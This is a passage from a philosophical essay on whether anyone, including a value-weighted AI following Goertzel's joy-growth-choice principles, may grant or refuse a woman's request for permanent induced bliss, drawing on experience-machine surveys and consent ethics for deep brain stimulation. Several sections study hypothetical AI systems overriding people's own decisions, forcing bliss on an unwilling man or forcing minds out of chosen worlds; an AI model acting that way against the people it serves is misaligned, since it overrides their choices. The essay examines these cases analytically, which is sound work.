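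A *k* of 1 is already high for anyone who thinks of choice as a quantity. Because the scores cover the rest of Ada's life, it makes stopping her as bad for choice as losing forty years of the fullest possible choosing. If overriding someone counts as a fixed loss instead, how much the AI respects her decision depends on her age. Suppose the loss equals ten years of full choice. With equal weights, the AI would stop Ada at 40 but let her go ahead once she was past 70 and had fewer than ten years left. With the joy-heavy weights, it would put Tom into bliss if he were 40 with the same life expectancy as Ada, but not if he were 77. Ada's age would stop mattering if she asked again every year and each refusal counted as the same loss, because the total loss would then grow with the number of years of choice the refusals saved.

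Goertzel mentions a case at the far end of this scale, the robots that look after people in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*. On his reading, their flaw is that they value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. In the worked example, this means giving choice a weight of 0, so no value of *k* could help Tom.

The score for joy is also open to doubt. Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel suggests that happiness can mean the state of a mind that decides enough of its destiny by its own free choice. In this sense, Ada might not be happy in bliss, because she would no longer be deciding anything. If bliss scored 0 for joy, even the joy-heavy AI would stop her unless *k* was above 5.5. Ada could reply that she had decided her whole destiny at 40, which should be enough. But this meaning is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's claim that people should be free to choose unhappiness.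 If happiness is getting what one chooses, it would be very hard to choose unhappiness and get it.

### Putting choice first

Goertzel's variant, Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, avoids the weights in cases like Ada's, so nobody has to specify *k*. It is a *choice-first rule*, meaning that it grants every choice that conflicts with nobody else's and uses other values, here joy and growth, only to settle conflicts. Because their choices don't conflict, Ada gets her procedure and Tom stays as he is.

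The rule needs a definition of conflict. Suppose Ada's brother wants her to refuse. If his wish counts as a conflicting choice, the two choices are compared on joy and growth. Using the scores above with equal weights for those two values, bliss gets 1 point for joy and none for growth, while ordinary life gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so her brother would win. If joy had 60% of the weight, Ada would win by 0.60 to 0.54. Most unusual decisions upset somebody, so a rule that counted every objection would leave very little to be settled by choice alone. Someone therefore has to decide which matters are the chooser's own business, and a choice-first rule has to ignore objections to those.

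Goertzel raises a different objection. He imagines that all the minds in the universe decide to play video games, each alone in its own simulated world. Their choices no longer conflict, so joy and growth are never considered. The rule would allow these minds to make themselves unhappy and refuse to grow forever. He considers this a weakness of the variant and a reason to favor the main version, which he thinks is more flexible.

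It is a fair description of what the rule allows. But every mind in the example has what it wants, and none has wronged another, so the description is an objection only if growth is good even when nobody wants it. Goertzel thinks it is, and says in the essay that he sees intrinsic value in growth and development. Someone who disagrees can think the same universe is going fairly well, apart from the minds that have made themselves miserable.

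The flexibility he likes also has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. For the main version to do better here, an AI acting on it would have to get minds out of their private worlds, or keep them from going in, even though every mind in the universe wanted to be there. Persuasion might be enough. If it fails, the AI has to either leave them where they are, as the choice-first rule would, or force them out.

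Ada's case is a stronger objection to the choice-first rule than the simulated worlds are, because the players in those worlds go on choosing. If they get tired of their games, they can want something else, and the rule would grant them that too. If everyone did what Ada wants to do, the rule would be satisfied at every step, but nobody would be left making choices. Someone who only respects choice can accept this, but wanting there to be "individuals that decide", as Goertzel put it in 2009, is a reason independent of growth to reject the rule.

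Goertzel was less sure about the ranking than his verdict on the simulated worlds might suggest. He ended the essay with a vote for Voluntary Joyous Growth but admitted to "strong inclinations" toward both the choice-first variant and the version without choice. He also hoped a broad group of people, rather than one person or a small research team, would settle which principle to use.

Goertzel's comments on practical politics also suggest how large he would want *k* to be. He doubted that anyone could guarantee that people would be able to go on living as they do now after a radical change in technology. The remaining options were to lie to people about the guarantee, convince them that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against the will of most of them. He preferred to convince them because this respected their free choice, even though he thought the future growth of the universe was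 at stake. This suggests a large *k* for forcing a change on people like Tom who don't want it. It is weaker evidence about Ada, who wants a change that Goertzel would consider a loss. *k* could differ between forcing a change on someone and preventing one they want, although the worked example uses the same value for both.

### If everyone chooses bliss

So far only Ada has asked for the procedure. Suppose all eight billion people ask for it, and machines can look after them. If the scores simply add up, it makes no difference that everyone agrees. The difference between bliss and ordinary life is eight billion times as large, but so is the loss from overriding everyone, so the limits on *k* stay the same.

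Growth probably doesn't add up like this, though. If Ada stops writing songs, other people will write some of the ones she might have written. Suppose that while everyone else carries on as usual, her absence reduces the universe's growth by only 0.1 units instead of 0.6. With equal weights, the limit on *k* falls from 1 to 0.5. If everyone leaves, nobody remains to make up for the lost growth, and the limit returns to 1. An AI with *k* at 0.75 would then let Ada go into bliss alone but wouldn't let everyone go. At some point it would have to start refusing people whose reasons were just as good as those of the people it had already accepted. It could hold a lottery or let the oldest go first, but whether Ada could go would still depend on how many other people had asked.

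Goertzel calls a species' decision to end its own existence the "Tao of Speciecide". If a species wants to do this because it thinks something better could use its matter and energy, he considers it compassionate to let it. He says that he is being deliberately outrageous and that he doesn't want this for humanity. Still, it is surprising that he would let a species destroy itself but criticizes a rule for letting minds play video games for ever.

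The two judgments are consistent if growth explains the difference between them. When one species ends itself, other minds can keep growing and have more matter and energy to use, but when every mind in the universe withdraws, growth stops. By this reasoning, whether humanity may choose bliss depends on whether AI systems or other minds will carry on creating new things. If they will, humanity's bliss is more like the first case, although the people in it would still use some matter and energy. If they won't, it is more like the second. This is a strange thing for humanity's freedom to depend on, since a woman on Earth might have to stay out of bliss because there was no life near any other star. But it follows from caring about growth in the universe rather than growth in each person's life.

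Goertzel also describes a principle, Human Preservationism, that forbids something close to this. It holds that keeping the human race going matters above all, so nobody may let humans leave the human condition behind, even if every one of them wants to. Goertzel thought the principle was consistent, but he knew of no serious transhumanist (someone who favors changing human nature through technology) who believed it. It would be a reason to stop eight billion people from choosing bliss, at least if living bodies in permanent bliss don't count as a continuing human race. It would be a much weaker reason to stop Ada, since the race would continue without her. It is also not a choice value, since a preservationist could stop everyone without claiming to protect their later choices. The principle therefore can't show that valuing choice requires anyone to refuse people bliss.

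He found a milder, related principle more appealing: Cautious Developmentalism, which means keeping things as they are if they are basically good and exploring changes only very slowly. In practice he favored a mixture of this and Voluntary Joyous Growth, which would be a reason to delay bliss for a whole population, perhaps for generations, while people studied its effects. That might be reasonable for humanity as a whole, but a delay of two generations would amount to a refusal for Ada, who has forty years left.

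### Goertzel's later writing

Goertzel kept the three values for some years after 2004, but his wording varied. Goertzel (2010), in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, recommends "pursuing joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings", which replaces choice with freedom but still sounds like promoting choice. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, trace the same three words to a 2006 work of his, but in their summary a friendly AI would advocate joy and growth while respecting the autonomy of human choice. On that wording, an AI could tell Ada that she was giving up too much, but it would have to let her decide. This is closer to the choice-first variant than to the main version of 2004, although Goertzel and Pitt don't present it as a change.

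The manifesto also treats every idea as open to revision, and Goertzel's recent work has a different emphasis. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) describes two drives that he expects in any mind that keeps developing. They are individuation, which means preserving its existence, boundaries and identity, and self-transcendence, which means growing into forms that its earlier versions could not have understood. He doubts that copying a particular set of human goals into an AI would give it coherent goals. He would rather give it goals about how its goals change, so that its goals either stay stable or change only gradually.

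Goertzel uses a theorem about contractions to argue that a system could modify itself and still end up with stable goals. A contraction is a rule F for moving from one state to the next that brings any two states closer together, so that the distance between F(*x*) and F(*y*) is at most *c* times the distance between *x* and *y*, for some *c* below 1. Applying the rule repeatedly brings the system ever closer to a single state that the rule leaves unchanged.

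The proposal is about AI systems, but it extends easily to a person who modifies herself. Permanent bliss stays the same once reached, so a demand for stable goals gives Ada no reason to leave it. A demand for gradual change would rule out a procedure that altered her overnight, but not a treatment that removed a twentieth of her interest in making decisions every year and left her in bliss at 60. Only the drive toward self-transcendence counts against both the procedure and the treatment, for the same reason that growth did in 2004.

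Goertzel doesn't seem to expect an AI's values to stay fixed. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that human value systems are self-contradictory and always changing, and that an AI's values could be more coherent but would also evolve. In the worked example, even moderate changes in the weights would greatly change what the AI does. If *k* were 0.5 and the weight of joy rose slowly from a third to 0.8, with growth and choice sharing the rest equally, the AI would first stop Ada, then let both her and Tom decide for themselves, and finally force bliss on Tom.

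Compassion has also become more prominent. In 2004 Goertzel considered making it a basic principle but decided not to, because he thought a moderate amount of it would follow from the others. In his October 2025 post *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he calls for AI designs that emphasize compassion and self-reflection, and he doesn't mention the three values. Compassion could count for or against granting Ada's request, since it might mean giving her what she longs for or trying to interest her in something else.

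The two drives, individuation and transcendence, appear again in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), which describes a design called MetaMo that ranks them above all of a system's other goals. In MetaMo, individuation includes respecting safety limits and avoiding destabilizing change, while transcendence includes exploration and openness to revision. The drives describe what motivates a mind, whereas Goertzel's three values describe what is good, so the newer work doesn't strictly revise the older. Transcendence has a lot in common with growth, and individuation is relevant to choice because a mind probably has to keep some identity to decide anything. But neither drive is a form of joy, and neither includes a duty to leave other people's decisions alone.

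## What people say when offered the experience machine

If Goertzel was right about how growth counts, whether Ada may have bliss can depend on how many other people want it. How firmly they want it also matters, because someone who values choice has less reason to honor a passing wish. Nobody can make Ada's offer yet, so the evidence comes from surveys about imaginary offers, and most of these surveys use Nozick's experience machine.

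### Nozick's machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a person floating in a tank while electrodes stimulate her brain, so that it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences beforehand, using a large library that businesses have compiled from other people's lives. After every two years, she has "ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank" to choose her experiences for the next two. While she is inside, she thinks everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them.

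If Ada entered this machine at 40, she would choose her experiences 20 times before she was 80. Even if each break lasted ten hours, she would spend only about eight days outside the tank. Permanent bliss would give her no breaks in which to choose. But unlike permanent bliss, the machine depends on her having false beliefs about where she is.

Nozick thinks most people would refuse, and he gives three reasons.

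- People want to do certain things, and not only to have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick says that somebody who has been in the tank for a long time is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. He therefore calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- The machine limits them to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

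All three objections also count against permanent bliss, and the remark about suicide seems to fit bliss better than it fits the machine. Someone who comes out of the machine every two years and chooses a polar expedition over a string of love affairs is still showing what she is like. Ada would never make even that kind of choice. But she would be alive and enjoying herself, so the comparison with suicide is loose, and people who value choice disagree about suicide anyway.

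Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he asks whether to plug in for the rest of one's life, with no memory of having done so. He adds a reason against plugging in: a person on the machine would apparently make no choices, and part of what people want is to actually choose, not just seem to. He doesn't conclude that nobody should ever plug in, since a limited stay might teach a person something or provide pleasures that are acceptable in small doses.

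Nozick asks whether you would plug in, which is a different question from whether anyone may stop a person who wants to. Someone could find the machine horrifying and still think her neighbor should be free to use it, as many people think about dangerous sports. Another person could long for the machine but vote to ban it because she didn't trust herself.

So even if everyone refused the machine, that would not show that anyone may stop Ada. It would make her request more surprising, which is some reason to check that she has understood the offer. If many people would accept, it is harder to treat her request as a sign of confusion.

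### People who are already inside

For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the machine. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, tested this on first-year philosophy and marketing students. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers reports that 66 of the 79 students who read the 1974 version (84%) chose reality.

Some people refused for reasons Nozick did not have in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% refused because they disliked the two-yearly breaks, the one feature that left the user some choice, and said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

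Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug. De Brigard gave the story to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24, and varied what he told each group about their real lives.

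| What the students learned about their real life | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

In a further version, the man warned that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% stayed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the prison version, in which 13% chose reality, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. Most people would presumably avoid prison whatever they thought about reality. The other groups, which are more informative, split about evenly, and the results for students told nothing about their real lives and students told about Monaco differed by one student. Still, if contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought, a clear majority should have unplugged when a pleasant real life awaited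 them.

One explanation is that participants didn't want to lose the people they knew. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, also criticized the small groups of participants, and ran his own version on a more varied sample from two countries. When leaving meant starting a new life from nothing, 71% chose to stay in the machine.

Weijers (2018) tested the importance of relationships more directly in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides. He asked 140 American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, considering only what was best for themselves, and 42% said they should. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. The second group would have lost real contact with their families either way, so most of them didn't think living in reality was reason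 enough to refuse.

### Changing who decides

Weijers's 2014 paper also includes a version meant to favor neither the machine nor reality. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He now has to choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. When asked what would be best for Boris, about 55% of the students picked the machine.

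That is far above the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. Weijers tested some intermediate versions, and his later slides break down the difference. Cleaning up the story, while still asking people about themselves, added about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added about 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added 12 more. So Boris's mixed past, which Weijers included to stop either life from counting as the normal one, accounts for less than a third of the change.

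In an earlier run of the Boris survey, in 2011, Boris "still made autonomous decisions" inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose it for him. For the later run, Weijers changed the wording so that Boris would only feel as if he were making decisions. Support for the machine fell by only about six points, which could easily be chance. It should have fallen sharply if the students had cared a great deal about real choosing. The two runs used different students in different years, and some students may have missed the changed wording, which was half a sentence in a long story. Even so, the results give little support to Nozick's suggestion that people want their choosing to be real.

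Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, doubts that the Boris result helps hedonism. In Weijers's story the machine is far more enjoyable than reality, so people could choose it even if they think reality also matters, but less than a great deal of pleasure. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were so much keener to avoid a life in prison than a life in Monaco. When Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

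The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave respondents no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Someone who thought there was even a small chance that reality mattered would choose it, just as a person might accept a free lottery ticket without expecting to win. The survey suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it, and Ada's request depends on that kind of exchange.

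### Pills and pure pleasure

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suspected that the machine's tank and electrodes were putting people off. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), they compared the machine with an experience pill, which makes experiences more pleasant, and a functioning pill, which improves how well a person functions. Of the participants, 29% said they would use the machine, 53% would take the experience pill and 89% would take the functioning pill.

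The experience pill differs from the machine in more than familiarity. A person who has taken it still sees the real world and can act in it, though her feelings may no longer suit what is happening around her. It is therefore hard to tell whether people were responding to the pill or to the life that came with it. The functioning pill is more useful here because it also changes people's lives, and almost everyone wanted it. Dislike of change therefore cannot be the whole reason so many refused the machine. People seem to have been more willing to accept a change that would help them do things than one that would replace doing things.

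Ada's bliss has no simulated world in it, and the closest survey to her case is Kelly Inglis's *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021). Inglis described a machine that provided nothing but pleasure, with everyone plugged in, and only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. Because the question was about all humanity, people who disliked leaving nobody outside might not mind one woman going in, for the same reasons that Goertzel's growth depends on how many people go in.

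These surveys also provide little evidence about how permanence affects people's answers. Boris's decision is final and Nozick's user comes out every two years, but the two stories differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much the breaks mattered. In 2018, 42% accepted Weijers's offer of a permanent place, so permanence doesn't put everyone off. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to offer two groups the same machine and let only one group change their minds later.

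### Status quo bias

Weijers and De Brigard explain the reversals mainly by status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define this as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and under 6% wanted the first group's.

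If the same thing happens with the machine, the refusals are weaker evidence that people value reality. Nozick's readers believe they live in the real world, so for them choosing reality also means staying put. De Brigard's story separates the two choices. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and suggests that people's dislike of risk may also contribute.

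However, a preference for what one already has isn't always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord mention an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. They may have grown fond of what they were given. People are much more attached to their families, and someone who returns to the machine to be with the children she remembers has an understandable reason.

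Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, replies that if such a preference is rational, it helps the case for hedonism, because people would then be right to prefer the life they experience to the real one. That inference seems hasty. A mother who goes back for her children is trying to be with them, and she might do so even if she expected to enjoy herself less. Her choice counts against the view that reality matters most, but it doesn't support the view that only pleasure matters.

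### The reversal test applied to Ada

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. Some people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would do more good than harm. Most will say no, which implies that the present level is about the best one. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given how many levels are possible, so they need to give a reason for it. If they can't, status quo bias becomes a likely explanation for their view. A LessWrong entry on the *reversal test* applies the same reasoning to people who think that longer lives would be worse.

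The test does not prove that keeping things as they are is wrong, since there may be good reason to think the present level is best. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

Ada's brother wants her to refuse maximum pleasure because of what she would give up for it. He wouldn't want her pleasure lowered either, but that doesn't show anything wrong with his objection. A test of his objection has to reverse the exchange. Suppose another clinic offers her a treatment that would let her make twice as many worthwhile decisions but halve her enjoyment of life. If he thinks she should refuse this too, he is claiming that her present mixture of pleasure and choosing is about right.

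Perhaps a person needs a fair amount of both choosing and pleasure, and a life with none of one is bad however much it has of the other. That would give him a reason to object to extremes, but not to favor exactly the mixture she has at 40. If he also objected to her giving up a little choosing for a little more pleasure, he would need to say why.

A second way to reverse the case is to start with Ada in bliss. Suppose she has been there since she was 20, and the staff could return her to ordinary life at 40. Unlike De Brigard's students, she can't decide this herself, because she would no longer be in permanent bliss if she were weighing whether to leave, so other people have to decide for her. Someone who would keep her from entering bliss but wouldn't wake her from it seems to prefer whatever condition she is already in.

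That combination is hard to defend for a person who promotes choice, because if forty years of choosing are valuable enough to justify refusing Ada's request, they seem valuable enough to justify waking her. A person who respects choice would leave Ada in bliss if Ada had chosen it, and would never have put her there otherwise. These answers depend on what Ada decided, whichever condition came first. Bostrom and Ord allow for this, because they apply the test only to judgments about whether consequences are good and leave open whether other moral rules restrict what people may do.

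### What a single answer is worth

If Weijers's groups were alike, at least 38% of students would recommend the machine for Boris but refuse Nozick's version for themselves. At most about three in ten of those who recommended it for Boris would also accept Nozick's offer. Such students needn't be inconsistent, because the stories differ in ways that could reasonably matter, such as how much happier the machine would make the person. But a researcher who had asked only one of the questions could easily have misjudged what students thought about experience machines.

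The same caution applies to Ada. A single yes to one description of the procedure would be weak evidence of a settled preference, and so would a single no. Status quo bias gives more reason to doubt a no, because it makes people favor the life they already have. It cannot explain Ada's request to leave hers, but something else might, such as the way the offerer described the procedure.

None of this makes her choice invalid. Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which doctors and patients considered surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Their preferences differed markedly depending on whether they read the chances of surviving or the chances of dying, although the facts were the same. Few people would say that a patient who agreed to surgery after hearing the chances of survival had not consented. If sensitivity to wording invalidated consent, hardly anyone could validly consent to an operation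 or an ordinary contract.

The comparison with surgery shows that consent can survive a framing effect, but not that the effect is harmless. Ada can't correct a mistake afterwards, and she has no illness that forces her to decide this month. She could easily hear the offer described first as forty years without pain or boredom, and then as never speaking to her brother again. If she wants bliss under both descriptions, there is little reason to doubt her because of framing. If her answer changes with the description, she may not have a settled preference yet, and it would be reasonable to ask her to think for longer. Whether anyone may make her wait is a separate question, because a duty to leave people's decisions alone would be very narrow if it covered only decisions that no rewording could have changed.

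## What valid consent to permanent bliss would need

A patient's consent to surgery is still valid if she heard only the more cheerful statistics, but consent can fail in other ways. Anyone who wants to refuse Ada without overriding a real choice has to show that her consent fails in one of them. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) discusses deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes surgically implanted in the brain. It gives three conditions for valid consent that most ethicists accept. Doctors must give the patient the information she needs in a form she can follow. She must be competent, meaning able to understand the information and use it to decide. And her decision must be voluntary, made without coercion or manipulation.

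### What Ada can know beforehand

Much of what Ada needs to know is ordinary medical information, such as the risks of the operation and what the equipment will do to her body. But some of it is unknown, because nobody has spent forty years in constant pleasure. In *Wireheading Done Right*, a defense of wireheading, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) claims that pleasure from electrical stimulation, unlike pleasure from a drug, does not seem to fade with use, but his only support is a citation of a fellow advocate.

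The clinic could admit that it doesn't know, and Ada could accept the risk, as people do when they join a drug trial. But she might be too hopeful. Beeker and colleagues report that depressed patients considering experimental brain stimulation tend to overrate the benefits and underrate the risks, though no more than other patients do. Of the methods researchers have tried, longer conversations with staff seem to improve people's understanding the most.

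In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Someone who has never eaten a durian can read about the fruit and still not know how it tastes, so she can't tell how much she would value tasting it. Paul is most interested in experiences that also change what a person cares about, such as having a child. Applied to Ada, her argument goes roughly like this.

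- To choose rationally by what her life would be like, Ada has to compare the value of living in bliss with the value of her ordinary life.
- She can't know what living in bliss would be worth to her until she knows what it is like, and she can't know that until she is in it.
- Bliss would also change what she values. Even if she could predict exactly how she would feel, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present values or her later ones.
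- So she can't make a rational choice in this way.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) illustrates the change in values with someone who has close friends and helps run an evening club for disabled adults. They prefer that life to a parent's, but know that if they adopted a child, they would then prefer being a parent. The usual advice to choose what one most prefers doesn't help, because it doesn't settle which set of preferences to use. Similarly, even if Ada knew exactly what bliss was like, she would still face the question of which of her selves has authority over the other.

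Ada doesn't need an exact value for bliss in order to choose it, which weakens the objection that she can't value it beforehand. If ordinary life is worth 50 to her and she is sure that bliss is worth at least 60, she can choose without knowing how much more it is worth. Suppose she is less sure, and thinks bliss is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100. The average is 60, which still favors bliss. But finding a basis for these numbers is hard. Ada has felt intense pleasure, so she can roughly imagine more of it. But her pleasures have always come from doing something or from something happening to her, and they have always ended. She may have no idea what pleasure would be worth to her if it came from neither and never ended.

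Paul's conclusion also doesn't establish that Ada can't consent. Paul's argument is about rational choice, and people can give valid consent for reasons that don't meet the standards of decision theory. Beeker and colleagues point out that patients often accept a treatment because the doctor seems trustworthy or because it "feels right". If consenting to an amputation required knowing what it is like to lose a leg, nobody could consent to a first one. The information condition covers facts that the clinic can disclose and Ada can understand. Extending it to knowledge that nobody could give her would require a further argument.

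Paul suggests that a person can also choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who she will become. This is a good reason to travel or have a child, but a poor one for Ada, because she would find out almost at once and never use what she learned to decide anything.

### Asking people who have been there

Prospective parents can ask parents what having children is like. Other people's histories can also show how someone's values are likely to change. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person who values self-direction joins the police knowing that recruits nearly always become more conformist. Ada is in an even better position, since she knows that once she is in bliss, she will want it to continue, if she wants anything.

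She has less testimony to go on, because nobody comes back from permanent bliss, but some people have been in brief states that resemble it a little. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* draws on interviews with 18 people who had brain electrodes for severe obsessions and compulsions. Seven had hypomanic phases, periods of unusually high mood and energy, for about two days after a change of settings. Most enjoyed these days and wished they had lasted longer, but two also found their high spirits a bit too much.

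*The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* quotes interviews with patients who have electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. One patient compares the moment the stimulation was switched on to suddenly falling in love. Another felt happier, less anxious and "somewhat more indifferent. Like: What do I care?"

Ada can learn from this how such states feel, and that some people find them too strong. The remark about indifference is a reason to be careful with any judgment that the state was worth having. If the current makes people care less about everything else, they may approve of it partly because they no longer mind what they are missing. Ada also can't infer much about forty years in such a state from two days of high spirits.

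### Parenthood and dying

If Ada's ignorance makes her consent invalid, then most parents' consent to having children is invalid too, since they are also ignorant of what they are choosing and their values also change. It seems better to accept that people can consent to something they don't fully understand, even if it will change their values.

An opponent could object that parents keep making decisions, whereas Ada would stop. But people also consent to dying, which ends their decisions just as completely. Competent patients refuse treatment that would keep them alive, and some countries allow euthanasia.

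*Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, describes the first Dutch case involving dementia, in 2004. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease had asked his doctor repeatedly for a year to help him die. An independent consultant agreed that he suffered greatly, but not that his suffering was unbearable. The consultant also doubted the man's capacity to decide, because he could not reason coherently when they talked. His settled wish was not enough to show competence. But the consultant doubted his competence because of how he reasoned, not because he was asking for something that would end all his choices, and Ada would pass the same test of reasoning.

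The consultant also noted that the man would suffer less as the disease progressed, because he would be less aware of what he had lost. So part of what he dreaded was a future in which he might not mind his condition, and Ada hopes for a future like that. Both judge a later condition by the values they have now, and it would be odd to let people do this only when they judge the condition to be bad.

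Dutch law requires unbearable suffering as well as a request, and Ada isn't suffering. This important difference between the cases concerns the reasons for helping. Suffering gives a doctor grounds to do what the patient asks, but it doesn't make the patient more competent or better informed, and severe suffering may well make her less so.

An opponent could say that neither comparison fits Ada's case. Parents may be wrong about what they are choosing, but they can complain and adjust. A person who chooses death can't do either, but afterwards there is nobody left to be badly off. Ada could end up in a condition she would have hated and be unable to say so. That risk is a good reason to make very sure that the procedure works. If it does, she will be enjoying herself, and the condition will be hateful only by standards she no longer holds.

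### A trial dose

If the problem is that Ada doesn't know what bliss is like, the obvious remedy is to let her try it. The clinic could put her into bliss on a Friday, bring her out on Monday and ask her again. She would then know something about the experience that she couldn't have learned from a description.

But the weekend might also change what she values, and then the person who answers on Monday isn't quite the person whose consent the clinic wanted on Friday. If her values stay the same, she can judge as she would have before, but she still hasn't experienced the part of permanent bliss that most needed judging, because she knows only what a weekend of pleasure is like for someone who expects to go back to work.

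*Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a German patient who went through something like a trial. He was 33 and had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessions and anxiety. When his battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

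| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both ratings and didn't drain the battery too fast. The next day, as he was about to go home, he asked for more. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

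Synofzik refused, telling the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups. In 2012 Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that doctors have no duty to go beyond the established therapeutic level because a patient wants it, just as patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. They didn't think it was necessarily unethical to make people happier in this way, but they objected that it had no proven benefit for those people and was expensive, at $20,000 for the system and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

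The comparison with a pacemaker is weak because, as Frank replies, few patients know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. All these reasons are reasons for a doctor not to supply a higher setting, and even a strict believer in respecting choice can let a doctor decline. None of them implies that the man was unable to consent to one.

His overnight change of mind matters for the trial dose. After years of illness, he may have needed a day to take in how good he could feel at 4 volts, which would make his second decision better informed. Or the session may have left him wanting more. His ratings fit both explanations, and he himself might not have known which was true.

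This makes a yes after a trial hard to interpret. Suppose the clinic thinks there is an even chance that permanent bliss would suit Ada by the standards she holds on Friday. If it would, there is a 95% chance that she will ask for more on Monday. If it wouldn't, the dose might make her ask for more anyway, with probability *c*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that bliss suits her is

0.95 / (0.95 + *c*) if she says yes, and

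0.05 / (1.05 − *c*) if she says no.

If the dose rarely creates a wish for more (*c* = 0.1), the trial works well. A yes raises the chance from 50% to 90%, and a no lowers it to 5%. If the dose usually does (*c* = 0.9), a yes raises the chance only to 51%, while a no still lowers it to 33%. Since Ada has already asked for bliss, the main use of a trial would be to let her change her mind. That would be very valuable, but a yes after the trial could not be relied on to supply whatever was missing from her earlier consent.

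The clinic could try to reduce *c* by waiting some months before asking, so that any craving had time to fade, and by checking whether she still cared about the things she used to. Some effects do end when the current is turned off. *What's in a "smile?"* describes a single patient in whom stimulation near the nucleus accumbens produced euphoria and a half smile on the opposite side of the face, both of which stopped when the stimulation did.

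Insisting on a trial raises a further problem, because Ada has to consent to the trial too, without knowing what it is like and even though it might change her values. If she can, this sort of ignorance doesn't prevent consent. If she can't, the clinic may not give her the trial. Less is at stake in a weekend than in forty years, which is a reason to take less trouble over the decision, but Ada knows equally little about what bliss is like in both cases.

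### Is she competent?

Beeker and colleagues take their account of competence from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A competent patient can understand the relevant information, judge it in the light of her values, intend a certain outcome and communicate her wishes freely. Ada can do all of this. She may be unable to do any of it after the procedure, but a patient's consent to surgery also remains valid while she is under anaesthetic.

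Doctors don't set the standard for valid consent very high. In research that Beeker and colleagues cite, only 5.4% of depressed inpatients showed impaired understanding when they consented to treatment, and 7.6% showed impaired reasoning. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* notes a substantial lack of data on how well brain stimulation patients make decisions. A clinic would have good reason to test Ada carefully, since she would lose so much if it made a mistake, as long as wanting bliss didn't by itself make her fail.

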